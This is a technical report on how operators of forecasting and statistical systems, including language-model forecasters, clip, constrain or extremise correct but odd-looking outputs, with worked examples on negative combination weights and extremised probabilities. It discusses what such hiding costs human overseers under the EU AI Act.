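# When correct but counterintuitive AI outputs are hidden from human overseers

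## What counts as correct but counterintuitive, and what counts as hiding

Weather services, statistical offices, hospitals and software companies run systems that compute numbers, and some of those numbers look wrong but are correct. For example, a method for combining forecasts may give one forecaster a negative weight, and a census method may produce a negative population for a city block. The people who run these systems often change or drop such numbers before anyone else sees them, and the practice has no settled name. Here, the *operator* is the person or organisation that runs a system and decides what others see of it. An *overseer* is a person who must judge whether to rely on the system's outputs and can act on that judgement. The *raw output* is the number the system computes, the *displayed value* is the number the overseer sees, and *post-processing* is any change to the raw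 output.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecasting system built on a language model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%, so the second chance cannot be higher than the first, and at least one of the forecasts is wrong. If the true chances are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts are off by 0.10, and replacing each with their average, 0.45, improves both. But if the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and averaging makes it less accurate. An overseer who sees the original forecasts can't yet tell whether to distrust the system, correct the numbers or hide them, but an overseer who sees only the averages doesn't know there was an inconsistency to deal with.

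### Four terms for judging a forecast

A single probability is hard to check, because the event either happens or it doesn't. Checks therefore need many forecasts, or several related ones.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, of 100 days with a stated 30% chance of rain, about 30 turn out wet. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, calls this property reliability in its guide to checking forecasts. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show whether today is more likely to be wet than any other day.

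*Bias* is error that points the same way on average, so it does not cancel when many values are added up. In a made-up example from CAWCR, a forecaster predicted rain on 120 days in a year that had 105 wet days, a ratio of 1.14, so the forecasts are biased towards rain. *Estimation error*, which comes from having limited data, need not favour either direction. Suppose a quantity is truly zero and two estimates of it are −3 and +3. Their average is correct. If an operator sets negative numbers to zero, the displayed estimates become 0 and 3. The first is now closer to the truth and the second is unchanged, but the average has moved from 0 to 1.5, so the operator has introduced an upward bias.

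The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, a forecast of 0.6 for one that does not happen scores 0.36, and the mean of the two is 0.185. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and scoring rules with this property are called proper. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 0.6. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and announcing 0.65 gives 0.2425. So if an AI's raw output is the best available estimate, an operator who displays a higher or lower value makes the expected score worse. If the raw output is badly calibrated,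 adjusting it can improve the score.

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability. The election pair is incoherent because it gives a 0.40 chance of a win by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of a win by at least 5%. Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set, some coherent set scores better under any given proper scoring rule, whatever happens. For the election pair, the squared errors add up to 0.61 if the candidate wins by 5% or more, 0.61 for a win between 1% and 5%, and 0.41 otherwise. Replacing both probabilities with their average, 0.45, lowers these sums to 0.605, 0.505 and 0.405. But the guarantee covers the sum, not each probability, so a person who only wanted the chance of a win by at least 1% may still have received a worse number.

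### Three senses of "correct"

An output is *correct as arithmetic* when the program computed what its designers specified from the data they intended. It is *correct as an estimate* when it estimates the quantity it is meant to measure well, judged by measures such as calibration, bias and typical error. It is *correct as a guide to action* when a person who acts on it in the obvious way does better than they would have without it.

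An output can easily be correct in one sense and wrong in another. In the election example, the system may not have malfunctioned. It answered two questions separately, and both answers may be correct as arithmetic even if one or both are wrong as estimates. A count of −3 people is stranger because it cannot be true of any block. It can still be correct as an estimate if the method that produced it is unbiased, so that its underestimates offset its overestimates elsewhere.

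An accurate medical prediction can still be a poor guide to treatment. Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients will not survive long even with a demanding treatment. Doctors withhold the treatment because of the prediction, the patients do badly, and the prediction looks confirmed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) formally describes a set of models whose use harms a group of patients, though the worse outcomes do not reduce the models' predictive power. The paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because its use has not changed the distribution of the data. A model's accuracy, even when measured after deployment, is therefore not enough to establish whether anyone should act on its predictions.

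A forecast can also be a poorer estimate but more useful for making a decision. CAWCR observes that where missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, deliberately forecasting it too often may be justified. The resulting forecast is biased, but it may guide a pilot better than an unbiased one.

In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) similarly separates three ways a forecast can be good: consistency, quality and value. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened, which is close to "correct as an estimate". Value is the benefit to people who use the forecasts, which is close to "correct as a guide to action". Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they announce. It corresponds to none of the three senses of "correct" because, for an AI system, it concerns the difference between the raw output and the displayed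 value.

An output is *counterintuitive* when it breaks a rule that the overseer expects it to obey. The rule may come from logic (e.g. counts never fall below zero) or from background knowledge (e.g. a serious illness raises a patient's risk). Whether an output is counterintuitive depends on who is looking at it, since a statistician and a patient will be surprised by different things.

### Ways of hiding

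In this report, hiding means any step that keeps an odd-looking output from the overseer, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. This includes steps that stop the system from producing such an output.

| Way of hiding | Example | Can the overseer work back to the raw output? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping: replacing every value beyond a limit with the limit | A count of −3 appears as 0 | No |
| Rounding | A probability of 0.004 appears as 0% | Only to within the rounding step |
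| Smoothing: averaging each value with its neighbours | Monthly figures of 30, 90 and 30 give a middle value of 50 | Sometimes, with the formula and enough of the series |
| Rescaling | Scores from −2 to 6 become scores from 0 to 100, so a raw 0 appears as 25 | Yes, with the formula |
| Constraining the fit: imposing a rule while fitting the model | A weight that would have been −0.2 comes out as 0 | No, because the constrained model never produced it |
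| Leaving out | A list of risk factors omits the one with the "wrong" sign | No |
| Building a display that cannot show the value | The needle of a dial that starts at zero rests on 0 when the reading is −5 | No, though a log may hold the reading |

Unlike the other methods in this list, which are post-processing, constraining the fit happens before the system computes anything. The operator rules out the counterintuitive weight, and the remaining weights usually shift to compensate. Logs of raw outputs won't show this, so detecting it requires refitting the model without the constraint and comparing the results.

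The last column of the table shows whether the overseer can undo a change from the displayed values alone. It doesn't show whether the operator kept the raw outputs. Clipped values look the same on screen either way, but someone investigating an accident a year later can recover the originals only if the operator stored them instead of overwriting them in the database.

Whether a change is disclosed is a separate question from whether it can be reversed. A footnote reading "negative values shown as zero" does not restore an original value of −3, but it warns the overseer that a zero may stand for a negative number. A rescaling can be reversed in principle, but if it is undisclosed, nobody knows there is a formula to invert. Convention can partly substitute for disclosure. Most readers assume that a figure of 12% has been rounded, but few would guess that a zero began as a negative number.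 Overseers are worst off when the operator cannot reverse a change and does not disclose it.

### Why operators do it

The operator's best argument starts from the fact that most strange-looking outputs are faults. A negative count usually comes from a bad subtraction, and a wildly high risk usually comes from a mistyped age. Yuan and colleagues say that language models' forecasts are usually incoherent, because people ask each question separately and nothing makes the answers agree. They add that contradictory numbers "offer little clarity" to someone making a decision.

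Overseers also have limited attention. If 100 outputs a day look wrong, 95 of them are faults, and each takes ten minutes to investigate, an overseer would need nearly 17 hours to find the five correct ones. People may also stop using a reliable system after seeing it produce a few numbers that look absurd, though this needs to be tested by experiment. And a change made for appearance sometimes improves accuracy too, as the averaged election forecasts did for the pair.

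This is a good argument for sorting outputs before they reach a busy person, but a much weaker one for silently clipping them. If 95 of the 100 odd values are faults, setting all 100 to zero fixes none of the faults and replaces values that were visibly wrong with plausible zeros. The argument is strongest when someone else examines the raw outputs and can fix what is broken. For example, a television viewer checking for rain doesn't need a list of software errors, provided that an engineer is reading one.

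### What an overseer needs

An overseer uses outputs for at least three jobs, and hiding affects each differently. The first is detecting faults. An impossible value is one of the easiest signs of a fault to recognise, because the overseer doesn't need to know the right answer, and clipping the value to a possible one removes that sign. The second is learning how the system works. If a model lowers the risk score of patients with a serious illness, a doctor can learn something from that about the data behind the model, even when the score is accurate. If the displayed list of factors leaves out the illness, the doctor gets a wrong picture of the model. The third is deciding when to override the system, which requires knowing both that an output is odd and how odd it is. A count of −1 may be ordinary estimation error where −4,000 is not, but clipping turns both into 0.

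The EU AI Act sets duties for providers, who put "high-risk" AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them. Either may be the operator who alters what the overseer sees. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, information that helps deployers do this, and must describe the technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret.

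Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system, and to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) highlights the purpose clause, which aims oversight particularly at risks that persist after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data governance and accuracy, have been applied.

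Neither article mentions raw outputs, clipping or post-processing, but there is a duty to enable people to detect anomalies, and they can't do that if the display turns every anomaly into a normal value. An operator could argue that a system's "output" is whatever appears on the screen, so a tidy and well-explained screen satisfies both articles. That reading seems less faithful to the text, at least when the operator does not disclose the changes.

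Nobody has to settle the question yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The technical standards meant to turn the Act's general wording into requirements an engineer can check are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated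 in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

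## Negative weights in combined forecasts

Combining several forecasts of the same quantity often works better than picking one. The standard method is a weighted average, and most people who use it do not allow a weight below zero. Negative weights follow directly from the theory that made the method popular, but they look like mistakes because they make the combined forecast fall when one of the individual forecasts rises. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights, and concluded that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. Dickinson's *Some Comments on the Combination of Forecasts* (1975) explained why some weights come out negative. Researchers now also apply these ordinary statistical methods to forecasts by language models.

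### The weight formula

Suppose forecasters A and B are both unbiased. Their errors (outcome minus forecast) have standard deviations a and b, which measure the typical size of an error. The correlation between the errors is r: it is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. If A gets weight w and B gets 1 − w, the combined error is w times A's error plus 1 − w times B's error. It is zero on average, and its variance, which here is the same as the mean squared error, is

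w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weights with the lowest variance:

weight on A = (b² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

weight on B = (a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the errors are identical. The sign of B's weight therefore depends only on the numerator, which is negative when rab is larger than a², or when r is larger than a/b. If A is the more accurate forecaster, B gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023), a study of negative weights, starts from the same condition. Two equally accurate forecasters never meet this condition, because each gets a weight of 1/2 whatever the correlation (*Combination of Forecasts*,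 lecture notes).

For example, let A's errors have a standard deviation of 1, B's a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation be 0.8, well above the ratio of 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8. A's weight is 2.4/1.8 = 4/3 and B's is −0.6/1.8 = −1/3. If A forecasts economic growth of 3.0% and B forecasts 2.4%, the combination is 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2%, which is higher than either forecast.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined forecast | Error variance |
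|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance | 4/3 | −1/3 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| Lowest variance without negative weights | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Weights inversely proportional to error variance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.88 | 1.31 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.05 |

Setting B's weight to zero raises the error variance by a quarter. Weighting the forecasts by accuracy alone, which ignores the correlation, does worse than using only A's forecast.

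### Why the combination lies outside both forecasts

B's errors tend to be larger versions of A's. When A is 1 point too low, B is on average 1.6 points too low (the correlation of 0.8 times 2/1). So B is usually below A when both are too low and above A when both are too high. If B is 0.6 below A today, that is evidence that both are too low. The best linear estimate of A's shortfall is one third of the gap, or 0.2, and adding it to A's forecast of 3.0 gives 3.2.

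With a lower correlation, the same gap, with B below A, would suggest that A was too high rather than too low. If r were 0.2, then when A was 1 point too low, B would on average be only 0.4 too low and so would be above A. B's weight would be +1/7, and the combination would be 2.91. B's weight is negative exactly when r is greater than a/b, which is when an error in A comes, on average, with a larger error in B in the same direction.

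A strongly correlated forecaster can therefore be as useful as an independent one. If the errors of A and B were uncorrelated, the best weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the error variance would be 0.80, the same as with a correlation of 0.8. B is useless only when r is 0.5.

The gap is weak evidence in any single case. If the errors are normally distributed, a forecast of 3.2 is closer to the truth than one of 3.0 about 54% of the time. An overseer who checked a handful of past cases would find that the negative weight had often made the forecast worse, and would need a long record to see the benefit.

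Armstrong writes in *Combining Forecasts*, a review of the empirical studies, that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, explain that forecasters usually work from overlapping information with similar methods. Radchenko and colleagues describe another way negative weights can arise, which doesn't require correlation. Suppose past errors suggest that this quarter forecast A will be 1 point too low and forecast B 3 points too low, and that the rest of their errors are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. B's best weight is then −1/6, because B's position relative to A indicates the direction in which both are wrong. Similar effects appear when aggregators push a probability beyond those of all the forecasters, and when a model gives a negative weight to an input that only helps to cancel noise.

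### The case for forbidding negative weights

The example treated the standard deviations and the correlation as known. An operator has to estimate them from past errors, and the weights can be very sensitive to the estimates. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, an estimated correlation of 0.90 gives the less accurate forecaster a weight of +0.04. Estimates of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 give weights of −0.38, −0.88 and −2.78.

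Mistakes of this kind can increase the error variance by far more than the ideal weight would reduce it. A weight of zero gives an error variance of 1.00. If the true correlation is 0.95, the ideal weight of −0.38 lowers this only to 0.98, while an operator who overestimates the correlation at 0.99 and uses −2.78 raises it to 1.68.

Radchenko and colleagues show that estimating the weight adds to the error variance. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the current forecasts, the added variance equals the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. In the first example, the gap has a variance of 1.8. The negative weight lowers the error variance by 0.2, so it stops being worthwhile once the standard deviation of the estimated weight exceeds 1/3. With two forecasters and 30 past pairs of independent, normally distributed errors, the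 added variance would be only about 0.03, and the operator should keep the negative weight. But the number of variances and covariances to estimate grows quickly with the number of forecasters. Fifty forecasters require 1,275 estimates, and a quarterly survey yields only 40 sets of errors in ten years. Collecting for longer helps only if the forecasters stay the same. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warn that if the process behind the errors changes, older observations may no longer be relevant.

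This is a large part of the usual explanation for why simple averages often beat weights that should in theory be better, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. According to the econometrician Graham Elliott, Bates and Granger had already noticed how well simple averages did and considered methods that did not use the optimal weights.

A ban on negative weights is a form of *shrinkage*, which means pulling noisy estimates towards a safer value. Jagannathan and Ma proved a version of this for share portfolios in 2003, and *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) restates it for forecasts. Fitting weights under the ban gives the same answer as lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances and then fitting freely. In the first example, B's variance falls from 4 to 2.8 and the covariance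 between the errors from 1.6 to 1, which lowers the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.6. With these values, B's best weight is exactly zero. An operator who forbids negative weights therefore acts as if the data exaggerate how similar the forecasters are. This is often reasonable, because when many correlations are estimated from little data, the highest are likely to be too high. Radchenko and colleagues accept that the ban can improve forecasts even when the true best weights are negative.

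### The European Central Bank survey

Each quarter, about 100 professional forecasters give the European Central Bank their predictions of inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area. Radchenko and colleagues used the surveys from late 1999 to mid-2018, leaving out anyone who had answered in fewer than 24 quarters. Growth fell outside the range of all the forecasts in 83% of periods at the one-year horizon and 81% at two years. The figures were 43% and 51% for inflation, and 37% and 43% for unemployment. A combination whose weights are non-negative and sum to one always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so no such combination could have matched the outcome in those periods.

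Negative weights therefore seem likely in this survey. For every variable and horizon, at least 40% of the weights the formula produced were negative. The weights for two-year growth forecasts ranged from −30 to +25.

The table gives the mean squared error over the last 16 quarters for four ways of handling the weights, divided by the error of a simple average. A number below 1 means a smaller error than the simple average.

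| Treatment of negative weights | Inflation, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | Growth, 1 year | Growth, 2 years | Unemployment, 1 year | Unemployment, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 8.96 | 3.81 | 0.87 | 5.34 | 1.07 | 4.63 |
| Set to zero after fitting | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Forbidden during fitting | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Allowed up to a limit chosen from earlier data | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

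Combining forecasts with unrestricted weights was less accurate than a simple average in five of the six cases, and in four of those the error was more than three times as large. Setting negative weights to zero after fitting removed nearly all of this extra error but improved little on the simple average, except for unemployment. Forbidding negative weights during fitting did better than zeroing them afterwards in five of the six cases, because the remaining weights could adjust.

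The last row shows the method that Radchenko and colleagues favour, which limits the sum of the weights' absolute values. Since the weights must sum to one, a limit of 1 rules out negative weights, and a limit of 2 lets the negative weights total as low as −0.5. The operator picks the limit that would have worked best on earlier data. Compared with banning negative weights during fitting, this method lowered the error by about a third for one-year unemployment forecasts and by 11% for two-year ones. It lowered the error by 1% and 4% for growth forecasts, and made no improvement for inflation. Most of the improvement over the simple average came from fitting weights under some restriction, and allowing negative weights added much only for unemployment.

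Some fixed limits did far better. With a limit of 2.5, the error for one-year unemployment forecasts was 0.20 times that of the simple average. For one-year inflation forecasts, the same limit gave 1.03 times the simple average's error, and an operator in 2014 would not have known which limit to choose.

The test also covers only sixteen quarters, and the study's significance tests compare each method with the simple average, not with a limit at zero. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard such differences are to detect. In its simulations, the best weight was 0.25 and the rival method used 0.5, yet a standard test found the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations. The survey is good evidence that unrestricted weights are dangerous when there are many forecasters and few quarters, but much weaker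 evidence about whether zero is the right limit.

### Separating variance from bias

Radchenko and colleagues simulated a series to test what happens when weights can't go below zero but the best weight is negative. Each value was −0.5 times the previous one plus a random shock. One forecast, the "no change" forecast, repeated the latest value. The other was a quarter of the value before that. The best weight on the "no change" forecast was −0.29, because high values tended to be followed by low ones. In each of a million runs, they estimated the weight from 30 observations.

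Without a limit, the estimated weight had a variance of 0.0125 and almost no bias. A limit at zero reduced the variance to 0.0001 but introduced a bias of 0.287, because almost every estimate became zero. The square of that bias is 0.082, more than six times the reduction in variance. The best limit, −0.26, reduced the variance to 0.0049 and caused little bias. That limit gave the forecasts a mean squared error of 1.123, compared with 1.107 for the ideal weight. By the variance formula, the error would be about 1.13 with no limit and about 1.25 with a limit at zero.

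They also proved that, for two forecasts and under mild conditions, the best limit is the true best weight. Raising an estimate that is too negative brings it closer to the truth, but raising one that is already between the truth and zero moves it further away. Raising a negative estimate of a count of people to zero always brings it closer to the truth, because the count can't be negative. A forecaster's best weight can be negative, so raising a negative estimate of it to zero can make the estimate less accurate.

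Negative weights do better in the simulation than in the survey, mainly because the simulation has one weight to estimate instead of dozens. When the researchers varied the strength of the link between successive values, forbidding negative weights was worse than allowing them in seven of the ten settings. In the survey, forbidding them was usually better than allowing them, though often not the best choice. Whether an operator should forbid negative weights to improve accuracy therefore depends on how many forecasters there are, how long their record is and how similar their errors are.

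### Readability as a separate motive

Many operators who forbid negative weights don't appear to have made that calculation. Zou and colleagues report that most combination methods require non-negative weights that sum to one, and they call the choice of constraints in practice "rather arbitrary". They also note that the rule makes weights look more like probabilities and assumes each forecast contributes positively to the result.

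In *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, Vitali and Pinson (2025) design a market in which forecasters sell predictions, of wind power for example, and an operator combines them for a client. They are unusually open about restricting the weights to non-negative values that sum to one "to improve interpretability", and they say that in general the weights could be negative. The restriction isn't needed to pay sellers fairly, because the market pays them for the accuracy of their own forecasts, so a negative weight would not cost them anything. Clients receive values for different probability levels, and the combined value for the 10% level can come out above the one for the 20% level. The operator removes this oddity too, by sorting the values into order before delivering them.

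Readability is a legitimate aim. A client can understand a forecast that is 80% A and 20% B, and may well distrust one that is 133% A and −33% B. But readability is no reason to expect better forecasts, and an operator pursuing it would forbid negative weights even when there are thousands of past forecasts to learn from.

Language-model forecasting comes closer to that situation. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts of real events once the outcomes are known. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups and asked whether two weaker models in each group could together match the one with the best Brier score. For each of 1,121 pairs, they learned one coefficient per model from about half of the group's questions and tested the combination on the rest. In 11 of the 16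 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model.

Peng and colleagues did not allow negative coefficients, and they give no reason for this where they define their methods. Instability is a weaker justification here than in the bank's survey, because each fit estimated two numbers from roughly 500 questions or more. The learned weights also did better than simple averages, with 28% of pairs matching or beating the best model, compared with 6% under equal weights. Another possible reason is that negative weights can produce impossible probabilities. For example, with weights of 4/3 and −1/3, forecasts of 0.95 and 0.50 combine to 1.10. But Peng and colleagues let their coefficients sum to more than one, so they already had to cap the result at 1.

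The restriction to non-negative coefficients probably made no difference to the highlighted pairs, because both coefficients were above zero in the best pair of every group. In other pairs, a model that mostly repeated its partner may have received a zero instead of a negative coefficient.

The study also shows that banning negative weights does not by itself make a combination easy to read. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a coefficient of 0.45 and Mistral Large with 0.23. If these models gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for an event, the combined forecast would be 0.59, far below both. Only weights that are non-negative and sum to one keep the result between the forecasts.

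### What an overseer loses

When B's weight of −1/3 is displayed as 0, an overseer is likely to conclude that B adds nothing, and someone who pays for B's forecasts might cancel the contract. If the combined forecast was using the negative weight, losing B would raise its error variance from 0.8 to 1.0. An overseer can't tell from a displayed 0 whether a forecaster is uninformative or repeats another's errors in a useful way.

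The sign of a forecast's weight also shows how to interpret a disagreement. Suppose A stays at 3.0 and B drops from 3.0 to 2.4. With a correlation of 0.8, people should raise their estimate, though most would lower it a little because they assume the truth lies somewhere between the two forecasts. An overseer who decides when to override the combined forecast needs to know whether a drop in B should raise or lower the estimate, and weights of 1 and 0 don't show this.

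Extreme weights also help detect faults. Weights of −30 and +25 in the central bank survey are a clear sign that the data cannot support the fit. If the operator sets the negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, the overseer sees an ordinary list of shares, with no sign that the fit failed.

Showing overseers the raw weights is also risky. A negative weight describes what B's forecast adds once A's is known, but an overseer may take it to mean that B is usually wrong and that they should do the opposite of what B advises. B's forecasts are in fact unbiased, and someone who had only B's forecast should use it as it stands.

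Sources can also largely repeat each other when all their weights are positive. Five equally accurate forecasters whose errors all have a correlation of 0.9 with one another each get a weight of +0.2. If each forecaster's error variance is 1, their average has an error variance of 0.92, compared with 0.2 for five independent forecasters. This matters for anyone who treats agreement among several language models as confirmation, because leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, according to work that Peng and colleagues cite. An overseer who wants to know whether sources repeat each other should ask for the correlations between their errors.

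An operator can keep the published forecast stable by restricting its weights and still give the overseer the error correlations and the weights from an unrestricted fit, each with its standard error. The overseer needs the standard errors because a weight of −0.3 may reflect a real overlap between two forecasters or may be noise from a short record.

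## Forecast probabilities that look too extreme or contradict each other

When forecasters predict whether an event will happen, rather than a quantity such as economic growth, the best combined forecast can again lie outside the range of the individual ones. For example, two forecasts of 70% can justify a combined forecast of 84%. *Extremising* allows for this by moving the averaged probability away from 50%, but the result looks overconfident to anyone who expects an average. One forecaster's answers to several related questions can also contradict each other, like the election forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50. An operator can avoid the extreme number by displaying the plain average, and can remove the contradiction by adjusting the answers until they agree.

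### How two forecasts of 70% make 84%

Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks at the evidence. Two forecasters each find one piece of evidence, and each then puts the chance at 70%. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so each piece of evidence has raised the odds from 1 to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If the two pieces are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds by 2.33 twice, giving odds of 5.44, or a probability of 84%. But if both forecasters read the same report, the second forecast adds nothing and the right answer is still 70%.

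The average is 70% either way. The right answer depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which nobody can tell from the two numbers alone.

Operators usually extremise with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ, the combined forecast P comes from

log(P / (1 − P)) = (d / n) × [log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + log(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))]

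where d is the extremising factor. With d = 1, two forecasts of 70% stay at 70%. Setting d = n is right when every forecaster has independent evidence and the event started at 50%. Ten forecasts of 70% would then make 99.98%, which would usually be far too confident, since ten people rarely have ten independent pieces of evidence. One compromise is to set d to √3, about 1.73, however many forecasters there are, which turns 70% into 81%. Some operators average the probabilities first and then multiply the log-odds of that average by d. This gives the same answer when all the forecasts are equal.

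Moving a forecast away from 50% is only right if the event's starting probability was 50%. Suppose it was 20%, and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 40%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by 2.67, so the correct combined forecast is 64%. An operator who used the formula with a factor of √3 would lower the forecast to 33%, because 40% is below 50%. Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, define extremising more precisely as moving a forecast away from the starting probability. Operators often don't know the starting probability.

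### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Suppose two forecasters each find evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, so each says either 70% or 30%. Both are calibrated. If their evidence is independent, the event happens 84% of the time when both say 70% and 16% of the time when both say 30%, but the average of their forecasts is still 70% or 30%. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. The average is therefore often not extreme enough and never too extreme, even though neither forecaster has made a mistake.

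The table gives the expected Brier scores.

| Forecasters' evidence | Average (70% when both say 70%) | Factor of √3 (81%) | Factor of 2 (84%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.193 | 0.182 | 0.181 |
| Identical | 0.210 | 0.223 | 0.231 |

An operator who is unsure how much the evidence overlaps has good reason to prefer the milder factor. It achieves nearly all of the possible improvement when the evidence is independent, and it does less damage than the stronger factor when the evidence is identical.

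According to Powell and colleagues, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in theory and with data that averages of probability forecasts, including weighted ones, are underconfident, and Satopää later extended this result to every method whose answer always stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. Satopää and Ungar (2015) explain that a weighted average does not behave as if it combines the forecasters' information. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, averages become more underconfident as the forecasters' views become more diverse, and the problem doesn't arise when forecasters always agree.

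In 2014, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremising. First, each forecaster has only part of the available information and is right to be cautious, but the group as a whole has more. Second, the limits of the probability scale bias the average toward the middle. Suppose the right answer is 95% and forecasters tend to miss by 10 points in either direction. One says 85%, and the other would say 105% but has to stop at 100%, so their average is 92.5%. Clipping causes the same bias, but here the scale limits the forecasts before the operator receives them.

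### Evidence from the Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence on human forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2011 to 2015 with IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable number on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The formula outperformed several widely used ways of combining forecasts. Satopää (2014) also cites a study by Mellers and colleagues in which extremising improved averaged forecasts of international events.

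*Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes the algorithm that produced the project's best predictions. It gave more weight to people with good records and people who updated their forecasts often, and it extremised the combined forecast according to how diverse the group was. When applied to small teams of "superforecasters", the project's most accurate participants, it beat the combined forecast of all participants by 10%. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of extremising, because the algorithm also selected better forecasters.

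*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* generally favours the practice but objects that the extremizing factor is one more number for an analyst to choose. Unless a group was already perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve its scores on past questions, so the test is whether a factor chosen beforehand improves scores on new ones. The right factor can also change. If a group that was underconfident for years learns to be bolder, keeping the old factor will make its forecasts too extreme.

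### What forecasting platforms display

Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people forecast without betting, shows a "community prediction" based on the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The median is the middle forecast when they are sorted, so it can never be more extreme than the most extreme individual forecast. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the figure as a robust combination of all individual forecasts. A median is robust in that a few absurd entries barely change it.

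Metaculus has also published a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good track records and is extremised (moved closer to 0% or 100%) to "compensate for systematic human cognitive biases". In *exploring metaculus community predictions*, it had a Brier score of 0.122 across all questions, against 0.127 for the community prediction. Some of this roughly 4% improvement may come from the weighting by track record.

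Metaculus's reason for extremising is that people are timid by temperament, whereas the worked example does it to add up separate pieces of evidence. Correcting for timidity can help even when people all have the same evidence. But Metaculus is a poor place to use a large extremising factor for adding up evidence, because the site encourages users to explain their reasoning in public comments, and the more they learn from each other, the more their evidence overlaps.

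Prediction markets avoid the choice by displaying a price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) took forecasts from Manifold, a play-money market, by reading the market's probability immediately after the latest bet. A trader who sees two others at 70% and knows that their evidence is independent can bet until the price reaches 84%. If someone is willing to make that bet, the market shows the number that a median would have hidden.

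An overseer can easily reverse an extremised figure if the operator discloses the factor. An overseer who sees 81% and knows that the factor was √3 can work back to an average of 70%, but still can't tell how many forecasters went into the average or how much evidence they shared. The operator has to provide the individual forecasts and some account of where they came from to show that.

### Opposite results with language models

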